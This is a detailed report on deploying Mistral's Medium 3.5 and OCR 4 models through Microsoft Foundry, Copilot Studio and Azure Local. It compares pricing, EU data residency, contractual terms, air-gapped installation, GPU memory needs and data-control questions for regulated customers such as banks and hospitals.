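Foundry offers two ways to run a model, and they are billed differently. In a serverless deployment, Microsoft manages the machines and the customer pays for each input and output token. With managed compute, the customer rents Azure virtual machines to run the model and pays for them by the hour, even when they are idle. Mistral AI's *Azure AI* describes both methods and lists Medium 3.5 and OCR 4 among the models on Azure, but it doesn't specify which model supports which method.

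Microsoft's catalogue entry for Medium 3.5 gives no price, although customers see one before they deploy. Microsoft says that model providers set the prices of their models in Foundry, so the best guide is what Mistral charges on its own service. At the April release, that was $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, according to *Mistral Releases Medium 3.5 and Remote Agents in Vibe Environment* (ypyl, 2026). The older Large 3 cost $0.50 and $1.50 when it arrived in Foundry in December 2025, according to Microsoft.

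An insurer that summarises 50,000 letters a month, with 2,000 tokens in each letter and 300 in each summary, would use 100 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. At Mistral's own price, Medium 3.5 would cost $150 for the input and $112.50 for the output, or $262.50 a month. Large 3 would cost $72.50 a month at its launch price. Both amounts are small for an insurer, but high reasoning effort would raise the bill for Medium 3.5 because the intermediate steps are billed as output. Agents also use many more tokens than summaries do.

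Mistral AI's *Pricing* lists document reading at $4 per 1,000 pages with OCR 4.1 and $5 with Document AI, which also fills in named fields. A hospital with 200,000 scanned pages would pay Mistral $800 for OCR 4.1 or $1,000 for Document AI. Microsoft's price for the same work in Foundry could differ.

### Where Foundry processes a prompt

When developers deploy a model in Foundry, they choose a deployment type, and this choice decides where the model processes their text. Microsoft offers three levels:

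- Global deployments can send a prompt to any Azure region in the world that has the model. Global Standard, the pay-per-token version, usually gets new models first and has the highest usage limits.
- Data Zone deployments keep processing within a group of regions, either in the United States or in what Microsoft calls the EU.
- Regional deployments keep it in the one region the customer selected.

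Each level can be offered as pay-per-token or as provisioned, which reserves capacity and responds more predictably under heavy use. Global and Data Zone deployments can process large batches of requests at half price, with a target turnaround of 24 hours. Not every model supports every deployment type.

Stored data, by contrast, stays in the chosen geography, such as Europe, whatever the deployment type. A customer can therefore have a European resource, a European address and European storage while a server in Texas processes the prompts. An auditor who checks only the service's address would miss this. InfoQ describes this situation for Claude, whose hosted version in Sweden was a Global Standard deployment.

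The EU data zone also extends beyond the EU. In May 2026 it included regions in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden, as well as Norway and Switzerland, which are not EU members. Microsoft says it can add others without notice. A separate Microsoft page about regions says that processing takes place within "any EU member nation", but the table on that page also lists GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, as available in the EU data zone from Norway and Switzerland. Most companies will not mind, but a public hospital whose rules mention the EU by name may need a regional deployment, if the model has one.

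### Keeping Medium 3.5 in the EU

A customer can probably confine Medium 3.5 to the EU in Foundry, although the evidence is indirect. By spring 2026, Microsoft offered the EU data zone for two other Mistral models, Large 3 and Document AI, but its list from that spring does not cover Medium 3.5. Large 3 gained the EU option after starting in December 2025 as a Global Standard deployment from a region in the western United States.

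The most specific claim comes from Gosign, a German company that sells access to AI models. *Mistral Medium*, its catalogue entry from late August, reports evidence of EU processing for Medium 3.5 in seven EU regions. Microsoft's data zone covers seven EU countries plus Norway and Switzerland, so Gosign may be describing the same zone. Gosign has a commercial interest in the claim, but a customer can easily check it by selecting a European region in Foundry and looking for a Data Zone or regional deployment of Medium 3.5. If Foundry offers neither, the customer cannot confine the model to Europe.

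A developer can choose the global option even when a European one exists. Gosign warns that without a block on the global endpoint, the EU commitment is "a settings question rather than a property". Azure Policy, Microsoft's tool for enforcing company-wide settings, can provide that block. Microsoft publishes a sample rule that stops anyone in the organisation from creating a Global Standard deployment.

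That rule blocks only one deployment type by name, so it doesn't cover the global provisioned, global batch and developer types. It would presumably also miss instant access, because it inspects new deployments and this Microsoft preview feature lets developers call a supported model without creating one. Instant access can process the request in any Azure region. A bank that wants an EU-only service should block every global type and find out separately how to turn off instant access.

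Data residency needs a separate check for fine-tuning. In Microsoft's spring list, the only Mistral model that customers could fine-tune in Foundry was Ministral 3B, a much smaller model than Medium 3.5, and only through global training, for which Microsoft makes no data residency commitment. If Medium 3.5 follows the same pattern, an insurer could keep its everyday prompts in the EU but still send thousands of old claims letters outside it to train the model.

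### Mistral as host in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is a Microsoft service, but *Connect to Mistral's AI models*, Microsoft documentation from May 2026, says Mistral hosts Medium 3.5 "outside of Microsoft". Suppose a hospital uses Copilot Studio to build an agent that answers nurses' questions about its medication rules. When a nurse types a question, Copilot Studio finds the relevant passages in the hospital's documents and sends them with the question to Mistral's servers, which generate the answer and return it. Mistral may therefore receive extracts from internal documents as well as the question, and two companies handle the text instead of one.

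Microsoft says that this processing takes place outside all its managed environments and audit controls, and that its customer agreements do not apply. The exclusions cover the Product Terms, the data processing addendum (the part of the contract that sets out how Microsoft handles personal data) and the Customer Copyright Commitment (Microsoft's promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims over AI output).

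| | Medium 3.5 in Foundry | Medium 3.5 in Copilot Studio (terms of May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Host of the model | Microsoft | Mistral |
| Contract for using the model | The customer's Foundry agreement, with extra conditions for Mistral's models | Mistral's terms of service |
| Terms for personal data | Microsoft's, as data processor | Mistral's data processing addendum |
| Commitment on location | Microsoft's, depending on the deployment type | None from Microsoft |
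| Service levels | Microsoft's, probably limited during preview | None from Microsoft |
| Copyright claims | Mistral defends the customer, with exceptions | Microsoft's commitment does not apply, so the customer depends on Mistral's terms |
| Release stage | Preview in August 2026 | Public preview, which Microsoft called experimental |

For most regulated companies, the Foundry contract is better. A bank that has spent years negotiating its Microsoft agreement and checking Microsoft's audits can reuse much of that work, whereas in Copilot Studio it has to assess Mistral as a new supplier. Some buyers will still prefer Mistral as host because they want a French company to run the model, but an American company is still involved because their prompts pass through Microsoft's software first.

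When Microsoft introduced the model, product manager Ben Appleby wrote in *Mistral joins Copilot Studio’s growing lineup of model providers* that Medium 3.5 helps European teams avoid the additional procurement work that a new model provider can bring. That is hard to reconcile with documentation that tells customers to accept a new provider's terms of service and data processing addendum. Customers may avoid a separate purchase order, but their lawyers still need to review both documents.

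Appleby also called Medium 3.5 an "experimental model" and recommended it for non-production use while testing continued. Microsoft was then offering it only to customers in early release environments, which receive new features first. By July it was part of the offer to regulated industries.

### Two switches for administrators

Medium 3.5 stays hidden in Copilot Studio until an organisation has turned it on in two separate places. According to Microsoft's documentation, the steps are:

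1. Someone with the Global administrator role, the most powerful in a Microsoft 365 organisation, opens the Microsoft 365 admin centre. Under the Copilot settings, they find the list of AI providers for other large language models and choose Mistral.
2. The administrator accepts Mistral's terms and conditions, selects the users or groups who may use the models, and allows the provider. The connection can take a few hours.
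3. In the Power Platform admin centre, which governs Copilot Studio, an administrator permits external models and decides in which environments. An environment is a separate workspace, such as one for testing and one for live agents.
4. An employee who builds agents can then select "Mistral Medium 3.5 (Experimental)" from the list of models.

Users also need a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant.

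The two switches would let a bank allow Mistral only for a ten-person innovation team, in a test environment with invented customer data. But in step 2 the organisation also accepts another company's contract, and the person who accepts it works in IT. The bank's legal and data protection staff should approve the terms first.

An administrator can block Mistral again from the same list. Microsoft warns that the service may take several hours to turn off fully, which may be too slow to contain a data leak.

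### Whose promise is "in-region"?

In the launch post, Appleby wrote that EU customers could use Medium 3.5 while "keeping data processing in-region". Microsoft does not guarantee this by contract. Its documentation excludes the model from its data residency commitments, so if a European hospital's prompt left the EU, the hospital could not claim that Microsoft had broken one of those commitments.

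The promise depends on Mistral, and given its European data centres, Appleby's statement may well be accurate. Neither the launch post nor the documentation identifies which Mistral endpoint, or server address, Copilot Studio uses. The endpoint matters because, according to Gosign's comparison of AI models, Mistral commits to processing data in the EU only at its EU endpoint, and famesystems' *IT Trends & Tips for Users* notes that even its regional service allows limited transfers to subcontractors elsewhere. The hospital should ask Mistral which endpoint Copilot Studio calls, since Mistral's contract is the one that applies.

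Microsoft calls outside AI providers "subprocessors" in a note about user permissions. A subprocessor is normally a company that a data processor hires and remains responsible for. The word doesn't fit Mistral here, because Microsoft's data processing addendum does not apply. The note is probably standard text for all providers, and a hospital should not rely on it as evidence that Microsoft is responsible for Mistral.

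These Copilot Studio terms date from May 2026. The July agreement or Ignite, Microsoft's November conference for business customers, could have led to new terms, for example if Microsoft began to host the model itself. A customer deciding now should read the version in its own admin centre and keep a dated copy.

### Which products carry the models

Foundry has the widest choice of Mistral models, including Medium 3.5, OCR 4, Large 4 and older models such as Large 3, Codestral for programming and the small Ministral models. In May, Copilot Studio had only Medium 3.5, and the July announcement added no others. A company that builds an agent in Copilot Studio with Medium 3.5 but wants it to read scanned forms with OCR 4 would have to call OCR 4 through Foundry, and the contracts for both products would then apply to the application.

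It is unclear whether customers can use Mistral's models in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the July announcement leaves out. In the May documentation, Microsoft says that customers can choose to use the models "with Microsoft 365 apps and features", and that the limits administrators set on each provider apply in both Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio. But it also says that Mistral's models power "Copilot Studio features", and it describes no way to select Mistral in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The broader wording may come from a template that Microsoft uses for every outside provider. Until Microsoft says otherwise, a company that buys Microsoft 365 Copilot licences should not count on Mistral's models answering questions in Word or Outlook.

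## Running the models on a customer's own servers with Azure Local

In Foundry and Copilot Studio, the customer's text goes to servers that Microsoft or Mistral runs. With Azure Local, a hospital can keep the model, the questions and the answers in its own data center and can disconnect from Microsoft completely, but it has to buy the GPUs and take over much of a cloud provider's work. The software left preview in November 2026, but in early December it was still unclear whether customers could get either July model through it.

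### From the server to the application

A local installation has six layers. From the bottom up, they are:

1. **Hardware.** The customer supplies the servers, including GPUs for a model as large as Medium 3.5.
2. **Operating system.** Azure Local runs directly on the servers, divides them into virtual machines and pools their disks. Gaynor (2026), in *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local*, an analyst report for the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, notes that customers pay for it by subscription and that it used to be called Azure Stack HCI.
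3. **Management.** Azure Arc lets administrators manage machines outside Microsoft's cloud as if they were part of Azure. They work through a control plane, the software that creates machines, sets permissions and installs updates.
4. **Containers.** Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system, starts containers, spreads them across the servers and restarts them when they fail.
5. **Model runtime.** Foundry Local runs on Kubernetes and loads the model into memory.
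6. **Application.** This is what employees see, such as a chat window or a program that sorts incoming forms.

According to Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?*, administrators write one description of the model and another of how it should run, including the number of copies and who can reach them. A program called the inference operator compares these descriptions with what is running and corrects any difference, so administrators don't start the model by hand. The model can come from Microsoft's catalogue or from the customer's own registry, a local store of software and model files.

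Foundry Local has two engines for generating text. The default engine uses the ONNX format and runs on CPUs or GPUs. The other, vLLM, is open source, needs GPUs and handles many requests at once. Mistral recommends vLLM for Medium 3.5. Both engines have an interface compatible with OpenAI's, so a developer can often move an application from the cloud by changing little more than the address and key.

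Microsoft also uses the name Foundry Local for a separate product that runs small models on laptops and other devices. Most of the customers in Microsoft's *Accelerate Edge AI Development with Foundry Local* (2026), such as the PDF software company Foxit, use the device product. Chevron is the example for Azure Local. Its engineer Ed Moore talks about offshore platforms with poor connections, but says only that the software "gives us a path" to running AI there.

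### One question in the connected form

Suppose a nurse wants a summary of a patient's last three discharge letters, and the hospital runs Medium 3.5 on Azure Local with a connection to Azure:

1. The nurse signs in. If the hospital uses Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, the sign-in goes to Microsoft's cloud, which returns a signed digital token.
2. The hospital's application fetches the letters from the records system. It sends them to Foundry Local with the question and the token, over an encrypted connection inside the hospital's network.
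3. Foundry Local checks the token's signature and the nurse's permissions.
4. Kubernetes passes the request to a server where vLLM holds the model in GPU memory.
5. The model writes the summary, and Foundry Local returns it to the application.

The letters and the summary can stay in the building as long as the application does not call a cloud service. Microsoft's cloud handles the sign-in through Entra ID and may also help check permissions. A hospital can avoid Entra ID for the model by using API keys, which are long passwords that the application sends with each request. The hospital would then have to keep its own record of which nurse asked what.

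Other information still goes to Microsoft. Azure Arc carries administrators' commands to the site and reports the state of the machines to Azure. Foundry Local can also update its list of available models from Microsoft's catalogue. A connected customer chooses an Azure region for this management link. In June 2026, Microsoft listed only two EU regions for Foundry Local, in Ireland and the Netherlands.

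Short connection outages should not stop the model. *Next-Gen AI with ThinkAgile MX650a V4 and Azure Arc-Enabled Foundry Local*, a Lenovo Press guide from the hardware maker, explains that Foundry Local stores signing keys and recent permission decisions, so it can keep answering authenticated requests while offline. But a nurse whose token has expired might still be unable to sign in.

Long outages cause more trouble. For servers managed through Arc, Microsoft marks a machine as disconnected after 15 minutes without a signal. The machine's identity certificate lasts 90 days, and the software tries to renew it once 45 or fewer days remain. If the certificate expires, an administrator has to register the server again, even after the network is restored. In December 2025, Directions on Microsoft (2025) also reported that Azure Local had to connect at least once every 30 days. The connected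 form therefore suits a factory with an unreliable connection better than a site meant to run without one.

### The same question without a connection

In the disconnected form, the control plane moves from Azure to the customer's site. Microsoft supplies it as an appliance, a ready-made virtual machine that runs some of Azure's management services (Microsoft, 2026). The nurse signs in through an identity system on the hospital's premises, and the application, Foundry Local and the model work much as before.

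Microsoft sells two versions of this under the name "disconnected operations", and only one is fully disconnected. According to Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local*, customers choose between them when they order:

- With limited connectivity, the appliance can connect to Azure, which simplifies updates and support. Traffic from the other servers stays on the customer's network.
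- With the air-gapped option, nothing connects to Azure. Staff carry updates in and, if they want Microsoft's help with a fault, carry logs out.

| | Connected Azure Local | Air-gapped Azure Local |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Stay on site | Stay on site |
| Identity | Entra ID or API keys | A local identity system or API keys |
| Management | From Azure, through Arc | From the appliance on site |
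| Updates and new models | Download from Microsoft | Staff download them elsewhere and carry them in |
| Monitoring | Machines report their status to Azure | The customer's staff do it |
| Licence and billing | Through an Azure subscription | A licence file, plus an annual term billed through an Azure subscription |

A hospital with an air-gapped installation still needs an active Azure subscription. It has to tell Microsoft how many processor cores it plans to manage, because the price depends on that number. The term is one year, paid monthly, after an optional two-month free trial. The hospital also picks an Azure region for its billing and support records, which Microsoft says contain no metadata from the installation.

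The customer's staff manage sign-ins and encryption certificates, watch for faults and attacks, make backups and replace broken parts. If other systems need to reach the model from outside the Kubernetes cluster, staff also install and maintain an ingress controller, the software that directs incoming requests. The current release uses NGINX, which Microsoft plans to replace, so staff will eventually have to migrate.

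Many hospitals already have tools for such jobs. At Ignite in November, Microsoft published a list of 22 partner products it had tested on Azure Local, including Veeam for backups, Splunk for security monitoring and Keycloak for identity. Each test covers particular configurations, so a product that works on connected Azure Local may not have passed testing on the disconnected version.

Microsoft has also tightened the default security settings. In version 2610, the virtual machine that runs disconnected operations meets 88% of the rules in a standard benchmark from the Center for Internet Security, up from 76%. Microsoft says it leaves most of the remaining rules unmet on purpose, in some cases because Azure Local would not work otherwise. It warns that the score is not a certification, so an auditor may still ask the hospital to justify each exception.

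### Carrying software and models into a closed site

For an air-gapped site, every file has to pass through a connected computer first. Microsoft's instructions amount to the following steps:

1. The customer obtains approval from Microsoft, then creates an entry for the appliance in the Azure portal.
2. An administrator downloads a licence file of less than a kilobyte and an appliance of more than 250 gigabytes, which can take several hours, along with the Azure Local operating system.
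3. Staff copy everything to a network share or portable media and install it on site. The licence file activates the appliance.
4. They download and import an expansion pack for Foundry Local. According to Microsoft's *Deploy Foundry Local as an Azure Arc extension in a disconnected environment*, it contains the software and installation files, which go into a registry on site.
5. They install two certificate tools from that registry, then Foundry Local itself.

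The customer also has to bring in the model's files. For Medium 3.5 these are at least 128 gigabytes, about half the size of the appliance, so they fit on a portable drive. The customer should scan the drive and check that the files match the publisher's versions, because nobody outside can repair a bad copy.

Updates follow the same path. Microsoft's version list shows a new release of disconnected operations in most months from August 2025 to April 2026. Each release works with a particular version of Azure Local, so a hospital cannot just take the newest file for each. If it imports updates every quarter, a known security flaw could remain on its servers for up to three months after Microsoft releases a fix, and longer if the hospital tests updates before installing them. The air gap makes such a flaw harder to reach from outside but does not protect against someone already on the hospital's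 network.

Models also need corrections. Mistral fixed a faulty configuration file in Medium 3.5 after release, and a closed site with the first version would have had worse answers on long documents until someone brought in the fix. The engine could also be a problem. At release, Mistral told users to install a nightly build of vLLM (the latest development version), but Foundry Local customers get whichever version Microsoft packages, so they should confirm that it supports Medium 3.5.

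A customer can start with the connected form and disconnect from Azure later. In November, Microsoft (2026) introduced a preview feature that moves management from Azure to the local appliance while applications and data stay in place. A bank could learn the system with Microsoft's help and then use this feature to go offline, though it may not want to depend on a preview for that step.

### What customers could install by December 2026

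In the July announcement, Microsoft and Mistral wrote that customers "can use Mistral models" in all three settings, including fully disconnected ones, but the software for running them on Azure Local was less finished than that suggests. ITPro's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella talks up sovereign cloud credentials* reported earlier in 2026 that disconnected Azure Local was generally available, but that only "qualified customers" could run large models on it. In June, Foundry Local on Azure Local was a preview that customers had to apply for. Patience nevertheless counted disconnected hosting as something companies could already deploy in July.

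Microsoft made Foundry Local on Azure Local generally available on 17 November, as InfoQ's *Microsoft Makes Foundry Local and GitHub Enterprise Local Generally Available* (2026) confirms. The release includes the model catalogue and the retrieval software. The service for building agents and the guardrails, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, are still in preview. The guardrails' preview status is a drawback for Medium 3.5, because Mistral's model card has no safety evaluation and a bank would probably want such a filter.

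Foundry Local is generally available, but its catalogue may not include every model. Microsoft named no Mistral model when it described the catalogue in November, and *Advancing sovereign AI with Foundry Local and Azure Local* (2026) named none the month before. Either model could still be in the catalogue, and a customer can check by opening it or asking for a dated list. Until then, the evidence that Microsoft offers these two models offline is the July announcement and what the company told analysts and reporters.

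Customers could plausibly run Medium 3.5 even if the catalogue lacks it, because they can bring their own "supported" models and Foundry Local includes the engine that Mistral recommends. An engineer could put the public weights in the company's registry and define the deployment for the inference operator. The customer would need the right to use those weights, which a large bank gets only with a commercial licence. The customer should also ask whether Microsoft's support covers the model or just the platform.

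OCR 4 has no public weights, so customers depend on Microsoft or Mistral to supply it. Microsoft says Foundry Local supports endpoints that Microsoft manages on the customer's site, including "proprietary and frontier models delivered through secured, local deployments". This fits Patience's account of OCR 4 running offline, but it does not confirm that OCR 4 is available that way. A hospital could also ask Mistral for its OCR 4 container and run it on Azure Local as an ordinary application, without Foundry Local.

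Microsoft also decides which customers can use the disconnected version of Azure Local. Gaynor wrote in July that customers must justify their business need to Microsoft. He also wrote that support, hardware, licensing and the limited choice of services make the product burdensome, and he recommends it only to organisations that already use Azure Local and Azure's management tools. A hospital that runs its servers on VMware would have to replace much of its infrastructure before it could load a model.

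The choice of hardware is limited too. In 2025, Microsoft offered the disconnected appliance on Premier Solutions, the top tier of systems it certifies for Azure Local. Lenovo's reference system for Foundry Local, the ThinkAgile MX650a V4, uses NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, which have 96 GB of memory each. Two of these GPUs could hold a compact copy of Medium 3.5 with 64 GB to spare, but they exchange data more slowly than the GPUs in NVIDIA's HGX systems, which are connected by dedicated links. Microsoft has announced support for the much larger HGX B300, in systems from Dell, HPE and Lenovo, but has not given a date. Before ordering, a customer should get written confirmation that the exact server is certified for both Foundry Local and the disconnected appliance.

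### How much memory Medium 3.5 needs

Medium 3.5 has 128 billion parameters, so its weights take up 128 GB at one byte per parameter and 256 GB at two. Hugging Face lists both 8-bit and 16-bit numbers in the published files, so the actual size is probably closer to 128 GB. Four 80 GB GPUs have 320 GB of memory in total, and eight have 640 GB.

The server also needs working memory. As the model reads a document, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again for each new word. This store is called the key-value cache, and its size per token is:

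2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The formula includes the 2 because the model stores both a "key" and a "value". Mistral's older Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, is a reasonable stand-in for Medium 3.5. It has 88 layers with 8 key-value heads each and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, each token takes about 0.36 MB. A loan agreement of 30,000 tokens would need about 11 GB, and a document that fills the whole 256k context window would need about 94 GB. Medium 3.5 may have a different structure, so an engineer should repeat the calculation with the values in its configuration file.

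Mistral's sample command for vLLM uses eight GPUs and lets the engine fill 80% of their memory. With that limit, the figures are:

| | Four 80 GB GPUs | Eight 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory the engine may use | 256 GB | 512 GB |
| Left after one-byte weights | 128 GB | 384 GB |
| 30,000-token documents at once | 11 | 35 |
| Full-length documents at once | 1 | 4 |
| Left after two-byte weights | 0 GB | 256 GB |
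| 30,000-token documents at once | 0 | 23 |
| Full-length documents at once | 0 | 2 |

These counts are upper limits, because the engine needs some memory for other purposes. Mistral's statement that four GPUs are enough holds for the one-byte version. With two-byte weights, four GPUs have no memory left for documents at this setting, and only 32 GB even at 90%.

Four GPUs are enough for an insurer that summarises short letters, since they could hold about 150 letters of 2,300 tokens each at once. A bank whose lawyers all submit long contracts at the same time should plan for eight GPUs or let some of the lawyers wait. The type of GPU also matters, because NVIDIA's older A100 is available with the same 80 GB of memory as the H100 but lacks built-in support for the 8-bit format of Mistral's files.

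Large 4's 1.05 trillion parameters take up about 1,050 GB at one byte each, well over the 640 GB that eight 80 GB GPUs can hold. Foundry Local can spread a model over several servers, and a single HGX B300 system, with more than two terabytes of GPU memory, could hold all of Large 4. Until HGX B300 systems arrive, a disconnected customer may have to stay with Medium 3.5.

### Buying a server or paying per token

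Server prices vary widely, so this estimate is rough. If an eight-GPU server costs $300,000 and lasts four years, it costs $75,000 a year. If it draws 7 kilowatts on average, including cooling, electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $12,000. Half of an engineer's time might cost another $75,000. The total is about $162,000 a year, before Microsoft's fees for Azure Local and any licence from Mistral.

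The insurer with 50,000 letters a month would pay $3,150 a year at Mistral's price per token, or about a fiftieth as much. To break even, it would have to summarise about 31 million letters a year, or roughly one every second. A hospital with 200,000 scanned pages to read has even less financial reason to buy a server, since OCR 4.1 would cost it $800.

The comparison is different for a programming agent, which might read a million tokens and write 50,000 in one long task. That task would cost about $1.88 at the same price, so the server would pay for itself at roughly 350 tasks per working day. A bank with several hundred developers could reach that number, although it might need a second server to handle busy times.

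A second server may be necessary anyway. If a hospital ward relies on a model running on one server, a breakdown would stop the service until a technician arrives. Directions on Microsoft reported in 2025 that disconnected operations significantly increase the resources Azure Local needs, because the control plane uses part of the customer's hardware. For most regulated companies, local hosting is therefore an extra cost they accept to keep data on site or to continue working when a connection or supplier fails.

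### Is disconnected use new?

Patience writes that Microsoft is closing "a genuine capability gap" by taking a proprietary frontier model offline. Licensed users could already run Medium 3.5 offline, so for that model Microsoft adds only packaging and support. Microsoft had also already announced in February, five months before the Mistral deal, that Foundry Local would run large models in disconnected environments.

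Other suppliers also sell packaged software for closed sites. SUSE, a European Linux company, publishes a procedure for its AI Factory that is much the same as Microsoft's. Staff download the software and models on a connected machine, transfer them and load them into a local registry. Cloudera's *Prerequisites for downloading and uploading Model artifacts in air-gapped environment* describes a script that fetches models from Hugging Face for closed sites. Either product could suit a manufacturer that already uses that supplier's software, provided the product supports Medium 3.5.

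A small manufacturer with good Linux engineers may need none of these products. It can install vLLM on one server and load the weights without having to justify its plans to anyone. But it would have to test every update and diagnose failures itself. Foundry Local is more useful to a company that runs several models on many servers and wants one way to manage them.

The gain is larger for OCR 4, because customers can't download it. But Mistral already offers large customers the option to run it on their own servers, so Microsoft adds another seller and a common platform. A hospital that buys from Mistral deals directly with the model's developer and can choose its own infrastructure. If it already has Azure Local and a Microsoft contract, buying through Microsoft may save it a separate negotiation, once Microsoft confirms that OCR 4 is available on Azure Local.

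Google offered proprietary models offline before Microsoft did. In August 2025, it announced that its Gemini models were generally available for air-gapped sites through Google Distributed Cloud, its counterpart to Azure Local. Gemini's newest models score far above Medium 3.5 on general tests, so a bank that mainly wants capability at an air-gapped site would do well to ask Google which versions it offers there. Mistral makes more sense for a bank that wants a European model or weights it can keep under its own licence.

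## Control over data: location, access and legal reach

A hospital that runs Medium 3.5 in its own machine room knows where its patients' letters are. In the cloud, it has to rely on contracts, and a promise to keep data in Europe covers only part of what it needs to know. Control over data involves five separate questions:

1. Location: in which countries do servers store the data, and in which do they process it?
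2. Staff access: which people, at which companies, can read it?
3. Keys: who holds the encryption keys, the secret codes that make scrambled data readable again?
4. Retention and training: how long does a company keep the data, and may it train models on it?
5. Legal reach: which states can order a company to hand the data over?

Settling one question about control over data, such as where it is stored, leaves the others open. An engineer on another continent with remote access can read data on a server in Paris. Even if all the engineers are European, a foreign court may have jurisdiction over their employer. A customer can hold the encryption keys to its stored files, but a model normally needs readable text, so the host has to decrypt the prompt first. A host that never trains on customers' data may still keep it for a month, and a court could demand it during that time.

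### What Microsoft keeps and reads in Foundry

In data terms dating from October 2025, Microsoft promises not to give prompts or answers to the makers of the models it sells directly in Foundry. The terms also forbid training a foundation model on them without the customer's permission. Mistral should therefore not see what a bank sends to Medium 3.5 in Foundry unless the bank asks Mistral for help. Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) allows the company to process personal data to support customers who use its models through a partner. For example, Mistral would receive a failed prompt if an engineer pasted it into a support request to the company.

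The model keeps no data between requests, but Foundry stores files that customers upload, examples for fine-tuning and, in some tools, conversation history. Customers can delete this data at any time. Microsoft encrypts it with its own keys and lets customers add one of theirs. To keep stored data to a minimum, developers can put each document in the prompt and avoid the features that store data.

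Despite the name, Microsoft may move prompts in regional deployments between regions within the customer's geography, for example to manage capacity. It commits only to processing them within that geography. A customer that needs its data to stay in one region should ask about this.

Microsoft's staff can read some prompts. Software looks for signs that a customer is breaking the rules on harmful use and may select a sample of prompts and answers when it finds them. By default, an AI model reviews the sample without storing it. If human review is also needed, Microsoft keeps the text in the customer's geography. For models deployed in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the reviewers are Microsoft employees based there who need a manager's approval to see the data. A hospital's notes on overdoses could plausibly trigger such a review.

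Some customers can apply to have human review turned off, along with the storage it requires. An administrator can then confirm in the Azure portal that storage is off, where an entry called "ContentLogging" should have the value "false". If storage is still on, the entry doesn't appear. Automated review may continue either way.

Microsoft warns that models in preview may have different privacy practices, including for abuse monitoring, and that some preview features don't support customers' own keys. Medium 3.5 was still in preview in August 2026, so a bank should get these commitments confirmed for that model by name.

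### The EU Data Boundary and Sovereign Cloud

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's programme for keeping European customers' data in the EU and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association, which include Switzerland. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that Microsoft had completed the programme in 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

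The boundary concerns location and does not affect which courts Microsoft must obey. Global deployments of Mistral's models in Foundry can process prompts outside the boundary, and Microsoft makes no residency commitment for those models in Copilot Studio. Microsoft has announced a stricter option for Microsoft 365 Copilot that keeps processing within a single country, but that option covers only models hosted on Azure OpenAI.

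Microsoft sells further controls under the name Sovereign Cloud. The range includes a public version in Microsoft's own data centres, a private version on the customer's premises and national clouds that partners run. Two of the controls that Microsoft announced for the public version in June 2025 deal with staff access and keys:

- Data Guardian puts Microsoft employees who live in Europe in charge of remote access to the systems. If an engineer elsewhere needs to get in, a European colleague has to approve and watch the session, and the system records it in a log designed to reveal tampering.
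- External Key Management lets customers keep their encryption keys in a hardware device on their own premises or with a company they trust. Azure has to call on that device to unlock stored data, so the customer can cut off access by withdrawing the key.

Data Guardian would help protect a bank's data from a careless or dishonest engineer. It is less useful against a court order, because the European employee who approves access works for the company that received the order.

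Customer-held keys are stronger protection, particularly for archives that nobody is using. But for Medium 3.5 to summarise a stored contract, the service has to decrypt it and pass the text to the model. Confidential computing is meant to protect data during this step by keeping it encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside a protected part of the processor. *The CLOUD Act*, an undated Microsoft briefing on US law, says this technology leaves the company unable to read data without the customer's help. Microsoft's data terms for Foundry models don't promise confidential computing for prompts. A bank should therefore ask whether it is available for Medium 3.5 rather than assume that Sovereign Cloud includes it.

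### Mistral's data terms in Copilot Studio

In Copilot Studio, the customer accepts Mistral's data processing addendum for the text that goes to Mistral. The March 2026 version allowed Mistral to train its models on customers' personal data unless the customer had opted out or used a product that was opted out by default. Mistral changed this wording in July, and according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to legal documents, the new text mentions only customers who have opted out. ConductAtlas's automated analysis finds no practical difference, but a customer that relied on a default setting should now opt out explicitly and keep the confirmation.

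Feedback is another exception. If a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in one of Mistral's own apps, Mistral AI may train on the question and answer as well as the rating. Copilot Studio has its own interface, so this may never happen there, but the customer should check whether ratings reach Mistral.

Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, a profile last checked in May 2026, reports that Mistral keeps API inputs and outputs for 30 days and doesn't train on data from the paid version. If Copilot Studio uses that API on paid terms, Mistral could keep an employee's question for 30 days. Mistral also has a zero-retention setting, but it is unclear whether Copilot Studio customers can use it.

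The addendum is a particular problem for hospitals because Mistral's description of the data lists the special categories of personal data as "None". Health data is one of those categories under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A hospital that sends discharge letters through Copilot Studio would be sending data that the description rules out, and should have Mistral amend the description first.

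Customers can check Mistral's compliance by first reviewing documents. If those don't answer their questions, they can have one on-site audit a year, with 90 days' notice. Both sides choose the independent auditor, and the customer pays for the audit.

### Mistral's American suppliers

Customers also give Mistral general permission to hire subprocessors. Mistral AI's *Who are your subprocessors, and how can I stay updated on changes?* directs customers to a list in its Trust Center, where they can sign up for email alerts. Customers have ten days after notice of a new subprocessor to object, and only on data protection grounds. If the two sides can't agree, Mistral may end the contract or the affected service.

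Google was the most important of these suppliers in the spring of 2026. Europe Alternatives describes Google's cloud as the main place where Mistral ran inference, by default in Ireland. The profile lists seven other American companies, including Cloudflare, which delivers web pages, and Twilio, which handles email. Europe Alternatives inferred several of them from technical traces on Mistral's website, and most of the companies probably never handle a prompt. Mistral has since been expanding its own data centres, so the list may have changed.

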